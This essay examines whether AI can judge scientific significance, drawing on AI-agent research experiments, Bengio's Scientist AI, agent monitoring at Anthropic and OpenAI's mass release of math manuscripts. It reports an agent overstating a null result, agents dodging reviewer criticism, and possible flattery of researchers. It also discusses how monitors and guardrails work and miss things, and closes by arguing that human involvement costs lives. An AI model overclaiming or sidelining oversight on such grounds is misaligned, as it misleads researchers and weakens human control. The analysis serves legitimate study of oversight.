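In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an AI agent only a broad area, applying a new technology to a problem in society. The agent listed possible questions, scored them on qualities such as impact and novelty, got criticism from a second model and chose one question. It then did the research and wrote a paper. Fujimura reported five consecutive runs, including a pilot, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

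The agents wrote 77 candidate questions on subjects from health to cultural heritage, but four of the five they chose used annual satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images that anyone can download. The last two relied on the same inventory of American wetlands. In one run, the question with the second-highest score was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent dropped it because it could not get access to the software.

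This resembles the drift towards data-rich topics among scientists who use AI, but the agents' instructions partly explain it. The instructions suggested problems that open data could address, and required a recent technology with accessible outputs and public data for checking the answers. The agents also had only a laptop for local computation and 12 hours to produce a draft. A human researcher under the same conditions might also have chosen satellite data.

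Small changes to the instructions coincided with large changes in the questions. In a development run limited to computer science, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about constraints on the run itself, such as storage and compression. Fujimura then removed that limit and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 questions were about society. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that whoever writes the instructions sets much of the agenda, even if the AI chooses every question.

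All five runs ended in a finished paper, and an AI reviewer reproduced the numbers in every first draft. Its main criticisms were about how the drafts interpreted them. In one run, the agent asked whether satellite embeddings help match wetlands with similar water patterns. The real embeddings changed the results no more than shuffled ones did, but the abstract presented the change as a finding until the reviewer objected.

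In 19 of 20 reviews of the final papers, other AI reviewers considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is not settled in advance. Humans have not yet evaluated the papers to test that conclusion.

### Failures of judgment and failures of execution

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that people had already chosen: the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built on. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing to answer each question.

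The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though people had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they gave up on these hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

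An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both papers also exceeded the page limit and were hard to read. Fixing these faults of execution would not have made the evidence convincing, so the agents' main failures were of judgment. They misjudged what evidence would settle the question, which criticisms were serious and when to abandon an approach. These are the third and fourth decisions the malaria foundation faced. The experiment does not test the first two, because people chose the goals and the questions.

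Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures came from poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early idea. They repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, and they plan to test newer models. Better models might correct these faults quickly, since the AI reviews already identified many of them.

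### What citations leave out

Citations are useful evidence of derived significance, because scientists often cite work that helped them with a larger question. But the number of citations also depends on how many scientists work on the subject. Suppose that 5,000 researchers study heart disease and 50 study trachoma, and that each has a 10% chance of citing a good paper in their field. A good heart disease paper will get about 500 citations and a good trachoma paper about 5, even if both help patients equally.

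A model trained on these numbers would learn to rate heart research higher. If funders followed its ratings, even fewer people would study trachoma, and the next model would have even fewer citations of trachoma research to learn from, in another case of Kitcher's ratchet.

Tong and colleagues reduce the bias by comparing papers only within the same field and period, but this removes the comparisons that matter most for setting a research agenda. A model trained only on pairs of malaria papers learns nothing about how much malaria matters compared with heart disease or distant galaxies.

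Scientific Judge also predicted which of two conference papers had the higher review scores and which of two papers attracted more attention online, but neither measure records tutored preferences. Review scores reflect the judgment of specialists, as Kitcher's internal elitism would, and online attention is closer to the untutored preferences he rejects.

Even specialists may value qualities that citations measure poorly. In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid explains that mathematicians tend to judge a result by the questions it raises. Settling a conjecture can be disappointing if it leaves nothing more to investigate. Citations can also take decades to arrive, as they did for Mendel. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss papers of this kind.

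Using citations as a training target adds another problem. Suppose a judge overrates any idea that claims impressive results, and one ordinary paper in 20 makes such a claim without good reason. The judge will rarely be wrong about ordinary papers. But a generator rewarded by this judge may learn to make the claim every time, which would make the error common. A judge that is highly accurate on published papers may therefore still be unsafe to use as a reward.

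### What a better test would need

A test of significance judgment should include many pairs of papers in which the more popular paper is the less important one. Suppose that in 80% of ordinary pairs, the more-cited paper does more for the goal people care about. A model that only predicts citations will then score 80%. If the testers instead choose 100 pairs where the more-cited paper does more for that goal and 100 where it does less, the same model will score 50%, no better than guessing.

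The testers would also have to specify the goals the research should serve, and then change them. A model might rank ten malaria projects for a foundation that wants to save children, and rank them again for one that wants to understand how parasites evolve. An unchanged order would mean the model was ignoring the goals. If the order changed, experts could check whether it did so for good reasons.

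This would test how well a model derives significance from goals that people supply. To test how well it judges the goals themselves, researchers would have to compare its priorities with those of real deliberating groups, as they would to test a forecast of the ideal agenda. A match could mean that the model judges significance, or only that it predicts what people will say.

A model's ranking of projects should also change with the goal, but not with irrelevant details such as the goal's wording. A commentary from Stellenbosch University on AI-generated questions for health research says that advocates should show that the results do not depend arbitrarily on the tool or on minor changes to the prompt. Testers could word the same goal in 20 ways and count how often the top project changes.

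Finally, testing the model's rankings would require doing some of the research. Funders could pay for a few projects that the model ranked highly and a few chosen at random from the rest, then have people who did not know the rankings judge what each had contributed. The random projects would help reveal what the model had wrongly rejected. A cheaper but weaker test would be to give a model only what scientists knew at some earlier date and see whether it picks the work that later proved valuable. This test is weaker because the historical record covers only projects that somebody pursued, so it cannot show whether a neglected question would have been worth asking.

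## Judging significance without interests of one's own

A model could rank malaria projects well without wanting fewer children to die. People often apply standards they do not share. A grant officer who finds worms dull can still tell which worm proposal best meets her agency's criteria, and an anthropologist who holds nothing sacred can learn which objects a community treats as sacred.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a statement "detached" when the speaker makes it from a point of view without adopting that view. A meat-eater makes a detached statement by telling a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it." If a system wanted nothing, all its judgments of significance would have to be detached.

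The comparison has a weakness, because the officer, the anthropologist and the judge all have interests of their own. Even if the officer has never been curious about worms, she has been curious about something, so she knows what she is looking for. A system with no interests would not have that experience to draw on.

### Whether an outsider can go on to new cases

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem through thick concepts, such as "cruel" or "chaste", which both describe and evaluate. Some belong to a particular culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it.

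Non-cognitivists hold, roughly, that evaluations express attitudes rather than state facts. As Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, explains, they think people can separate a thick concept's description from its evaluation. An outsider could then master "cruel" by learning the description alone. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this does not work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

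1. The acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluating them. A surgeon who causes pain need not be cruel, and a joke that causes none may be.
2. A list of past examples therefore gives an outsider no rule for new cases. As Wittgenstein pointed out, any finite list fits many different rules.
3. Insiders agree about new cases because they share a sense of what matters.
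4. Someone who does not grasp the point of the concept cannot reliably extend it.

Philosophers call the claim in the first step shapelessness. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks thick concepts cannot be separated into parts must accept both shapelessness and a radical holism. On this holism, the same feature can count for an evaluation in one situation and against it in another.

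McDowell meant his argument to cover evaluative concepts in general. Kitcher looked for an aim of science that does not depend on human interests and did not find one, which suggests that significance is shapeless too. For example, the death of the dinosaurs and the origin of language have little in common except that people wonder about both.

Bernard Williams took a middle position in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He thought a perceptive observer could learn to anticipate how a community would use a concept without sharing the community's values. But the observer would have to use imagination to grasp the concept's point, rather than treat it as just a strange way of sorting neutral facts. The anthropologist can do this because he can imagine holding something sacred. It is unclear whether a language model has any equivalent of this imagination.

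Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell that shapelessness is what we would expect if a word like "funny" reflects a tendency in people. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them, but an outsider with no sense of humour could still learn what is funny by studying the people who laugh. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that the things an evaluative word applies to must share a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words, because people learn the word from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones.

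Language models make both replies more plausible. They learn patterns that nobody can state, and their training data contain a vast record of what people have laughed at, condemned and wondered about.

The significance of a new root question is harder to judge, because a system cannot derive it from older questions. Suppose a survey of a remote desert finds beetles that arrange pebbles in spirals, and also finds that the pebbles in one dry riverbed are 3% heavier on average than those in the next. Neither finding has any known use. Most people would probably want to know about the beetles but not the riverbeds, and a model could predict this from what people have written about birds' nests and spiders' webs.

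McDowell's argument is stronger when a discovery is unlike anything people have reacted to before, because their past reactions then fit several predictions about how they would react to it. An insider can notice whether the discovery intrigues her, but a model can only infer whether it would intrigue people. On Williams's view, the model would also need to understand why people are curious at all. On Blackburn's view, the model could show the discovery to 50 people and see how they react. This would work for occasional unfamiliar discoveries, as long as the model could recognize them as unfamiliar.

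### Whether anything has to matter to the judge

The philosopher John Haugeland made a more sweeping claim, that "computers don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes, he thought computers have no sense of self that events could diminish or enlarge. He also thought that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who has felt guilt, shame or embarrassment. His example was a story that a translator could not put into German without understanding what was embarrassing about it.

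This has not held up well as a prediction about performance. Language models now translate embarrassing stories competently, whether or not they can feel embarrassment. A defender of Haugeland can say that the models' apparent understanding comes from writers who did give a damn. That may be true, but such understanding could still be enough to predict that people will care about the beetles.

Haugeland's claim is more convincing if giving a damn includes taking responsibility for a judgment. A biologist who decides that the beetles deserve ten years of her career has a strong reason to keep checking whether she was right, because she could be wasting those years. A model loses nothing if it is wrong. Developers can train it to avoid only the mistakes that somebody detects, and nobody may ever find out that a neglected phenomenon deserved attention. This is a reason to leave the final decision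 to people who will live with the consequences, though the model's advice may still be useful.

### Predicting, applying and acting

To say that a system "judges the significance" of the beetles could mean that it does any of three things.

An AI might predict what people would find significant, for example that 70% of adults who heard about beetles that build spirals would want to know why they do it. This is a claim about people, and it is true or false in the same way as a claim about beetles. The AI needs evidence to make it, but no interests or goals of its own, just as a doctor can predict that a patient will crave salt without craving any herself.

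The system might apply people's standard and conclude that the beetles deserve curiosity. This differs from prediction because people can misapply their own standards. Kitcher's natural curiosity is healthy curiosity, so what is on a celebrity's shopping list would not become a root question just because most people in a survey wanted to know. The system would have to consider what people regard as trivial on reflection, and give reasons they could recognise. The standard exists only because people have interests, but a system can apply it without having any, as long as the standard settles the case.

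Sometimes the standard does not settle whether something is significant. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a law that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a truck, and a judge can say so whatever she thinks of the law. But if a child arrives on an electric scooter, the judge may have to decide what the ban ought to cover. Similarly, if half of all thoughtful people found the beetles fascinating and half found them dull, even after a long discussion, there might be no correct answer for an outsider to discover. Someone would have to decide whether to treat the beetles as worth understanding for their own sake, and that decision would influence later ones. Making it requires interests of one's own. A system without any could only report the disagreement, choose at random or follow a rule that somebody else had supplied.

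Finally, the system might act to advance what is significant, by sending drones to film the beetles or postponing other work to pay for the study. It needs a goal to do this, since it has to choose actions that help the study happen, but it does not need to care about the study. A chess program pursues checkmate without caring about chess, and a civil servant can carry out a policy she considers pointless.

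A non-agentic system could therefore predict what people would find significant and apply their standard where it settles the question. It could not decide the unsettled cases for them or act to advance the research.

### A scientist with no preferences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for such a system, called Scientist AI. LawZero, a non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares it to an ideal scientist who understands nature "without predilection about how things unfold".

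Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only "actions" would be to compute probabilities.

It has two main parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data. Each theory gains weight if it fits the data well and loses weight if it is long, because every extra bit needed to state it halves its prior probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose the theory that spirals attract mates has a weight of 0.7, and the theory that they collect dew has a weight of 0.3. Someone asks whether the beetles would mate less if a researcher removed their spirals. The first theory puts the chance at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, so the answer is:

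0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The system starts afresh with each question and keeps no memory of earlier ones.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to keep human preferences from becoming the system's own. Before training, software would convert most text into records of who said what. "Red is the best color" would become a record that a certain person said so. "Those spirals are fascinating" would presumably be converted the same way, so the system could use it as evidence about people without learning to imitate their enthusiasm. The paper specifies what this software must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm.

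The design suits prediction better than judgment because the arguments for its accuracy cover only statements that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it would discover moral truths. The arguments cover statements like "Most informed adults would want to know why the beetles build spirals," but may not cover "The beetles deserve curiosity." To address the second statement, people would have to write down a standard and ask whether the beetles meet it.

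In the 2026 paper, people decide what counts as harm and describe it in ordinary language, and the system allows for different interpretations. A system could treat significance the same way. Suppose it gives three readings of "worth understanding" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the beetles have a 90%, 60% and 10% chance of qualifying under them. Their overall chance of qualifying is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02, or 65%. But when a system is unsure about harm, it can usually be cautious by withholding its answer. With significance there may be no cautious option, because ignoring an important phenomenon also has a downside.

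Bengio and colleagues also want training to be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards the system for the effects of its predictions. A model trained to win users' approval might learn to tell every researcher that their work is important, but Scientist AI's training would not reward such flattery.

Another difficulty is that forecasts of curiosity can make themselves true. If the system announced that people would love the beetles, newspapers might cover them and people might come to love them, whereas after a forecast of boredom nobody might hear of them. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the system's answer influenced nobody. In the 2026 version, when several forecasts would each come true if released, the surrounding software picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit. Picking among equally safe forecasts amounts to setting part of the research agenda,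 so people would have to choose the criteria with that in mind.

### Choosing experiments

In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would suggest experiments and people would carry out or simulate them. The new data would change the weight given to each theory, and the cycle would repeat. The system would favour experiments with a high expected information gain, meaning those likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right.

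Removing the spirals has an expected gain of about 0.46 bits, where settling an even choice between two possibilities gains 1 bit. Counting the pebbles in a riverbed to find out whether their number is odd or even would gain the full bit. By this measure, the pointless count is the better experiment. People therefore have to say which theories they want to distinguish before the system ranks experiments. They could also have the system multiply each experiment's information gain by the predicted share of people who want the answer. If 70% wanted to know about the spirals and 0.1% wanted to know about the pebbles, the spirals would rank far higher. That rule would also be a value judgment, but one that people had made and could change.

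*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system cannot work out what causes what unless it acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. Correlations alone could not show whether spirals attract mates or whether healthy beetles build more spirals. The objection is right about correlations, but a system can learn from experiments that people perform. The post's prediction that AI systems free to seek out information will outperform Bengio's is harder to answer. In a robotic laboratory that runs all night, waiting for a person to approve each experiment could be a serious disadvantage.

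### Whether the whole system is an agent

Someone could remove the delay by writing a short program around the system:

1. The program asks what a researcher who wanted to explain the spirals would do next.
2. It carries out the answer, for example by sending instructions to a drone.
3. It adds the result to its next question and starts again.

The system still only answers questions, but the drone is now pursuing a research goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats the ability to generate actions towards an objective as central to agency, and the system and drone together have that ability. The LessWrong post argues that even the program may be unnecessary. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include instructions for building an agent, and people might follow them.

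*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends partly on where we draw its boundary. If we draw it around the answering system alone, we find no agent, but if we also include the program and the drone, we find one. Both descriptions can be accurate. So calling the answering system non-agentic does not show that people are directing the research.

Bengio and colleagues accept that such a program can turn Scientist AI into part of an agent. In the 2025 paper, they propose a guardrail in which another copy of the system estimates how likely each action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. The copy must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They also say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Scientist AI would forecast the consequences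 of an action proposed by an agentic program, such as installing a software patch. It also calls for independent checks.

Their main reply in the 2026 paper is that any agency would sit in program code that people can read and audit, not in the learned weights of a neural network. They leave the safety of agents built this way to future work. For the answering system itself, they prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous version:

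chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of error before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind would require a system to make many mistakes that fit together.

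A research agenda can go wrong without any such coordination. If people with a neglected disease write little online, the system may underestimate how much they want a cure. The same mistake would recur in every ranking, and the bound does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. A guardrail designed to detect harmful actions might also miss the problem, because each decision to study something else would look harmless.

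Readable code is still an advantage. If a program pursues only questions that at least 60% of informed adults would want answered, critics can object to the threshold and have it lowered. But if a program's instruction is "follow the most significant lead", people who read it would learn almost nothing about which leads the program would follow, because that would depend on the answering system's forecasts.

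People could let the program choose experiments freely within a question they had approved, and require it to stop when a lead pointed to a new question. If a drone sent to map riverbeds found the beetles, the program would report them, along with a forecast of how many people would be curious and how uncertain that forecast was. People would then decide whether to study the beetles.

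## How much of the agenda people have time to decide

How much of a research agenda people can decide depends on how many choices the research produces and how long people take to make each one. A panel could discuss the spiral-building beetles in an afternoon. But if a thousand drones each reported something equally odd every week, the panel would need a thousand afternoons a week, so it would have to ignore most of the reports or let a machine choose among them.

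### How many choices agents face

Anthropic published figures on its internal agents in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from 0 to 5 and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, Claude would also identify the problem, which Anthropic says has not happened in any of the work it measured.

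The 26% figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so others will find it hard to check.

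Most of an agent's decisions are trivial, such as which file to open. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 30,000 agents makes one choice an hour that affects the direction of research, such as whether to drop a hypothesis. (If these agents made all of the billion decisions in August, each made about 45 an hour, so this assumes that about one decision in 45 affects the direction of research.) That is 720,000 such choices a day. A person who spends five minutes on each can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing them all would take 7,500 people, or 10,500 if they have weekends off.

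Five minutes is long enough to read a summary and object to it, but too short to deliberate. If panels of 20 discussed every choice for five minutes, the work would need 150,000 people.

### How long people take

In April 2015 the organisers of the Dutch National Research Agenda tried to ask the whole country what science should study, inviting anyone to submit a question. They received about 11,700 questions. Panels of scientists helped condense these into 140 broader ones, and the organisers presented the agenda that November. The agents in the illustration would face 11,700 choices in about 23 minutes.

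A question from a Dutch citizen could occupy a laboratory for years, so it is much bigger than the choices an agent makes each hour. But even with seven months for the whole exercise, the organisers merged questions to save time. Each of the 140 merged questions stands for about 84 originals on average, so someone who asked about her own rare disease may find only a general question about health.

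The James Lind Alliance, a British programme, goes into more depth on a narrower subject. It brings together patients, carers and clinicians concerned with one condition to agree on ten research priorities. About 1,000 people sent some 4,100 responses to its partnership on Parkinson's disease, which published its list in 2014. From these, the organisers identified 94 distinct questions that existing research had not answered. In another survey, 475 people narrowed the questions to 26, and 27 people then met to choose the final ten. Such a partnership usually takes a year or more.

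Much of that year is spent finding participants, sorting their answers and checking what researchers already know. AI could do a lot of the sorting and checking in days, but it could do little to shorten the meeting, where a neurologist may learn from a patient that poor sleep troubles him more than tremor does. Anthropic has made a similar point in its account of possible futures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company wrote that even AI that improves itself could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend.

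In one of those futures, people still set the research direction, but companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000. Each person would direct as much work as 1,000 people do now. In an eight-hour day, they would have about 29 seconds to direct what one person now does in a day.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have already had to deal with research that arrives faster than they can read it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving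 problems that stumped researchers*.

Nearly eight weeks after the release, about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) takes that figure from OpenAI's repository. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

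Even after a computer has checked a proof in Lean, people still have work to do. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. So a reader who studied the paper would not have been studying the proof that the computer checked.

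Reading a result can now take far longer than writing it. OpenAI says the average result used computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, the model would take 46 days to produce 372 results one after another, not counting its failures. If one expert needed two months to read each result carefully, which is a guess, reading them all would take 62 years of expert time. A mathematician at Monash University writes in The Conversation's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems in the collection but could not understand the paper that claimed to solve it.

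People made some judgments of significance here, but most were OpenAI's. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed them. Infobae notes that OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

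A large release also changes what other people work on. A mathematician who spends the winter checking a manuscript has less time for her own questions, so whoever chose the 722 has set part of her agenda. OpenAI has promised to support workshops and conferences on the results, which will help with the reading but also draw more mathematicians to the problems it picked.

### Making human judgment go further

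People could decide only the goals and the budgets. A legislature might set 20 research goals once a year, with a weight for each, and leave the rest to agents. This takes very little time, and it is roughly what legislatures do now. But people would lose control over how small choices add up. If each of 50 successive choices diverted 2% of the remaining effort away from a goal, only about 36% of the effort would still serve it at the end, although nobody would have objected to any single step. An audit after every ten choices would catch the drift when about 18% of the effort had been diverted.

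Another approach is to send people only the choices with the highest stakes. Anthropic does this for security. An automated monitor checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. After more automated review, about 50 cases a week reach a person, or one transcript in every one to two million.

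Such a ratio may be tolerable if the monitors can recognise danger, but a neglected research question rarely looks dangerous. An agent that drops a promising lead on trachoma sets off no alarm, so a monitor would have to judge the significance of choices to decide which ones to send to people. It could compensate for poor judgment by sending more of them. If 100 reviewers each assessed 96 choices a day, it could send them 1.3% of the 720,000, which leaves considerable room for false alarms. But it would still miss important choices that it consistently rated as unimportant.

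Escalation does let people focus quickly on a problem when everyone agrees that it matters. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Researchers had verified it by the following week, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The hypothesis was 167 years old and needed no monitor to draw attention to it, but most of the 372 problems are not nearly as well known.

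Random sampling selects choices for review without relying on a machine's assessment of their importance. If 5% of the agents' choices are bad, one reviewer who looks at 96 a day has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If one choice in 10,000 is bad, the agents make 72 bad choices a day, and the same reviewer will take more than three months on average to find one. Sampling therefore works well for measuring common faults but not for catching rare ones. It also tends to find faults after the agents have acted, which matters more in research on hospital patients than in mathematical proofs.

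Or people could slow the work until they can keep up. With 100 reviewers approving 9,600 choices a day, only 400 of the 30,000 agents could keep working, and people would lose whatever the other 29,600 would have found. A company that slowed down alone would also lose ground to its rivals. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up.

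### Shortlists drawn up by AI

The remaining option is for AI to cut a long list to a short one that people then choose from. An AI that writes the shortlist can steer the choice, as it can when it briefs a panel. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which people gained influence as the list got shorter, and compared people's preferences with the AI's.

They wanted to find the ten most important scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the ten most important questions for 2026, in five fields from physics to economics. For each list in each field:

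1. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, read summaries of recent research and proposed 100 candidates each.
2. The same models voted to cut the 600 candidates to 100.
3. Thirty graduate students and 70 AI agents voted for as many of these as they liked. All votes counted equally, and the top 30 went through.
4. Ten professors and 30 AI agents had ten votes each. A professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's, so the professors held 70% of the voting power.

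Zhao and colleagues then measured how differently people and AI spread their votes, using a distance that is 0 when the two patterns are identical. They report this distance for one field, artificial intelligence.

| Voters | Distance on past breakthroughs | Distance on future questions |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students and AI agents | 0.394 | 0.370 |
| Professors and AI agents | 0.209 | 0.352 |

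In the final round, people and AI agreed much more about which achievements had mattered than about which questions would matter in the future. Seven of the ten professors, but none of the 30 agents, voted for a question about how to build common standards for evaluating AI systems. The researchers suggest that the professors cared more about practical infrastructure and the agents more about theoretical capabilities. They conclude that human judgment is still needed for questions about the future.

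The evidence for this is thin. Among the graduate students the pattern was, if anything, slightly reversed. The ten professors had ten votes each, which gives only 100 votes over 30 candidates, and there was no second group of professors to show how much experts differ. All the AI voters were GPT-5 playing different characters, so their votes are closer to one opinion than to 30. Agreeing about the past is also easier, since the winners are already known from news coverage and citations.

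Whatever caused the disagreement, the voting rules gave professors 70% of the power in the final round, after AI had proposed the questions and done most of the screening. Seven professors' votes were worth 49 points in that round, more than all 30 agents could give to any candidate. In the round before, the agents had 70 votes and the students 30, so a question that every student wanted and no agent did would have lost to one that only 31 agents liked. If time is short, it may be better to give people a strong say early, for example by letting each student save one question from elimination, even if that makes the final list longer.

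### A test for what to delegate

Heidari and Mohseni approach the shortage of time by asking which tasks people can give up. Their test has two parts, and a task has to pass both:

- **Human understanding.** The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends.

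They split the second job between two groups. The public, its institutions and the communities that research affects decide on goals, priorities and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The line between the two is blurred because a choice of method can include a value judgment about how much evidence is enough. In those cases, the groups should decide together.

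The test does not hand whole phases of research to people or to AI. It divides the work within each phase:

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher chooses, within the public's priorities |
| Choosing a method | Propose methods and criticise them | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
| Carrying it out | A lot in some fields, such as screening papers for a review; little in others, such as living with the people one studies | Enough skill to do and check the work |
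| Checking results | Almost everything, including fixing routine bugs | Researchers understand any error that changes a result |
| Interpreting results | Offer other readings | A named author answers for each conclusion |
| Writing | Extend and polish an argument | Authors work out the argument first and can defend every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A reviewer known to the editor judges the central argument |
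| Training | Help students once they are competent | Students first practise the core skills unaided |

These are defaults that each field can change. They save the most time on checking and, in some fields, on carrying out the work. They save the least on choosing questions and interpreting answers, where the 720,000 choices would accumulate. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate routine choices, so how much people must decide themselves depends largely on how many of the 720,000 count as routine. Sorting the choices into routine and important ones also requires someone to judge significance.

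### Whether a name prevents rubber-stamping

Rules about how researchers should think are hard to enforce because nobody can see whether a scientist chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one the AI ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask for something others can check. A named person must answer for each question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. Colleagues can test this in grant panels, talks and replies to reviewers by seeing whether that person can defend the choice without the AI's help.

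This is a sensible response to the problem, and it would expose a scientist who had approved a proposal without reading it. It works less well as the number of proposals grows. A researcher who is the named person for 500 questions a day has less than a minute for each. She may be entitled to reject any of them, but she has no time to find a reason to, and if anyone asks why she approved one, she will probably repeat the AI's reason. The rule is meaningful only if there is a limit on how many questions one person can answer for. Heidari and Mohseni accept a similar limit elsewhere, when they say that human peer review will survive only if journals restrict how many papers each author submits.

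The reviewer's rejection rate is a poor measure of whether her authority is real, since a good system would make few proposals that deserve rejection. Her employer could include 20 proposals with known flaws in every 200 and count how many she stops. If she approves 18 of the 20, her approval means little. It would also help to know what happens when she rejects a proposal. If a rejection leaves 1,000 agents idle and her manager complains about the cost, her authority is only formal.

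Asking for a name does have one advantage that a count of rejections doesn't measure. If OpenAI had named a person for each of its 372 problems, mathematicians who suspected the model had posed some of them would have known whom to ask.

### The cost of waiting for people

Someone with a fatal disease may not care whether anybody understands the cure. If the disease kills 50 people a day and AI working alone could find a treatment a year sooner, involving humans would lead to 18,250 more deaths.

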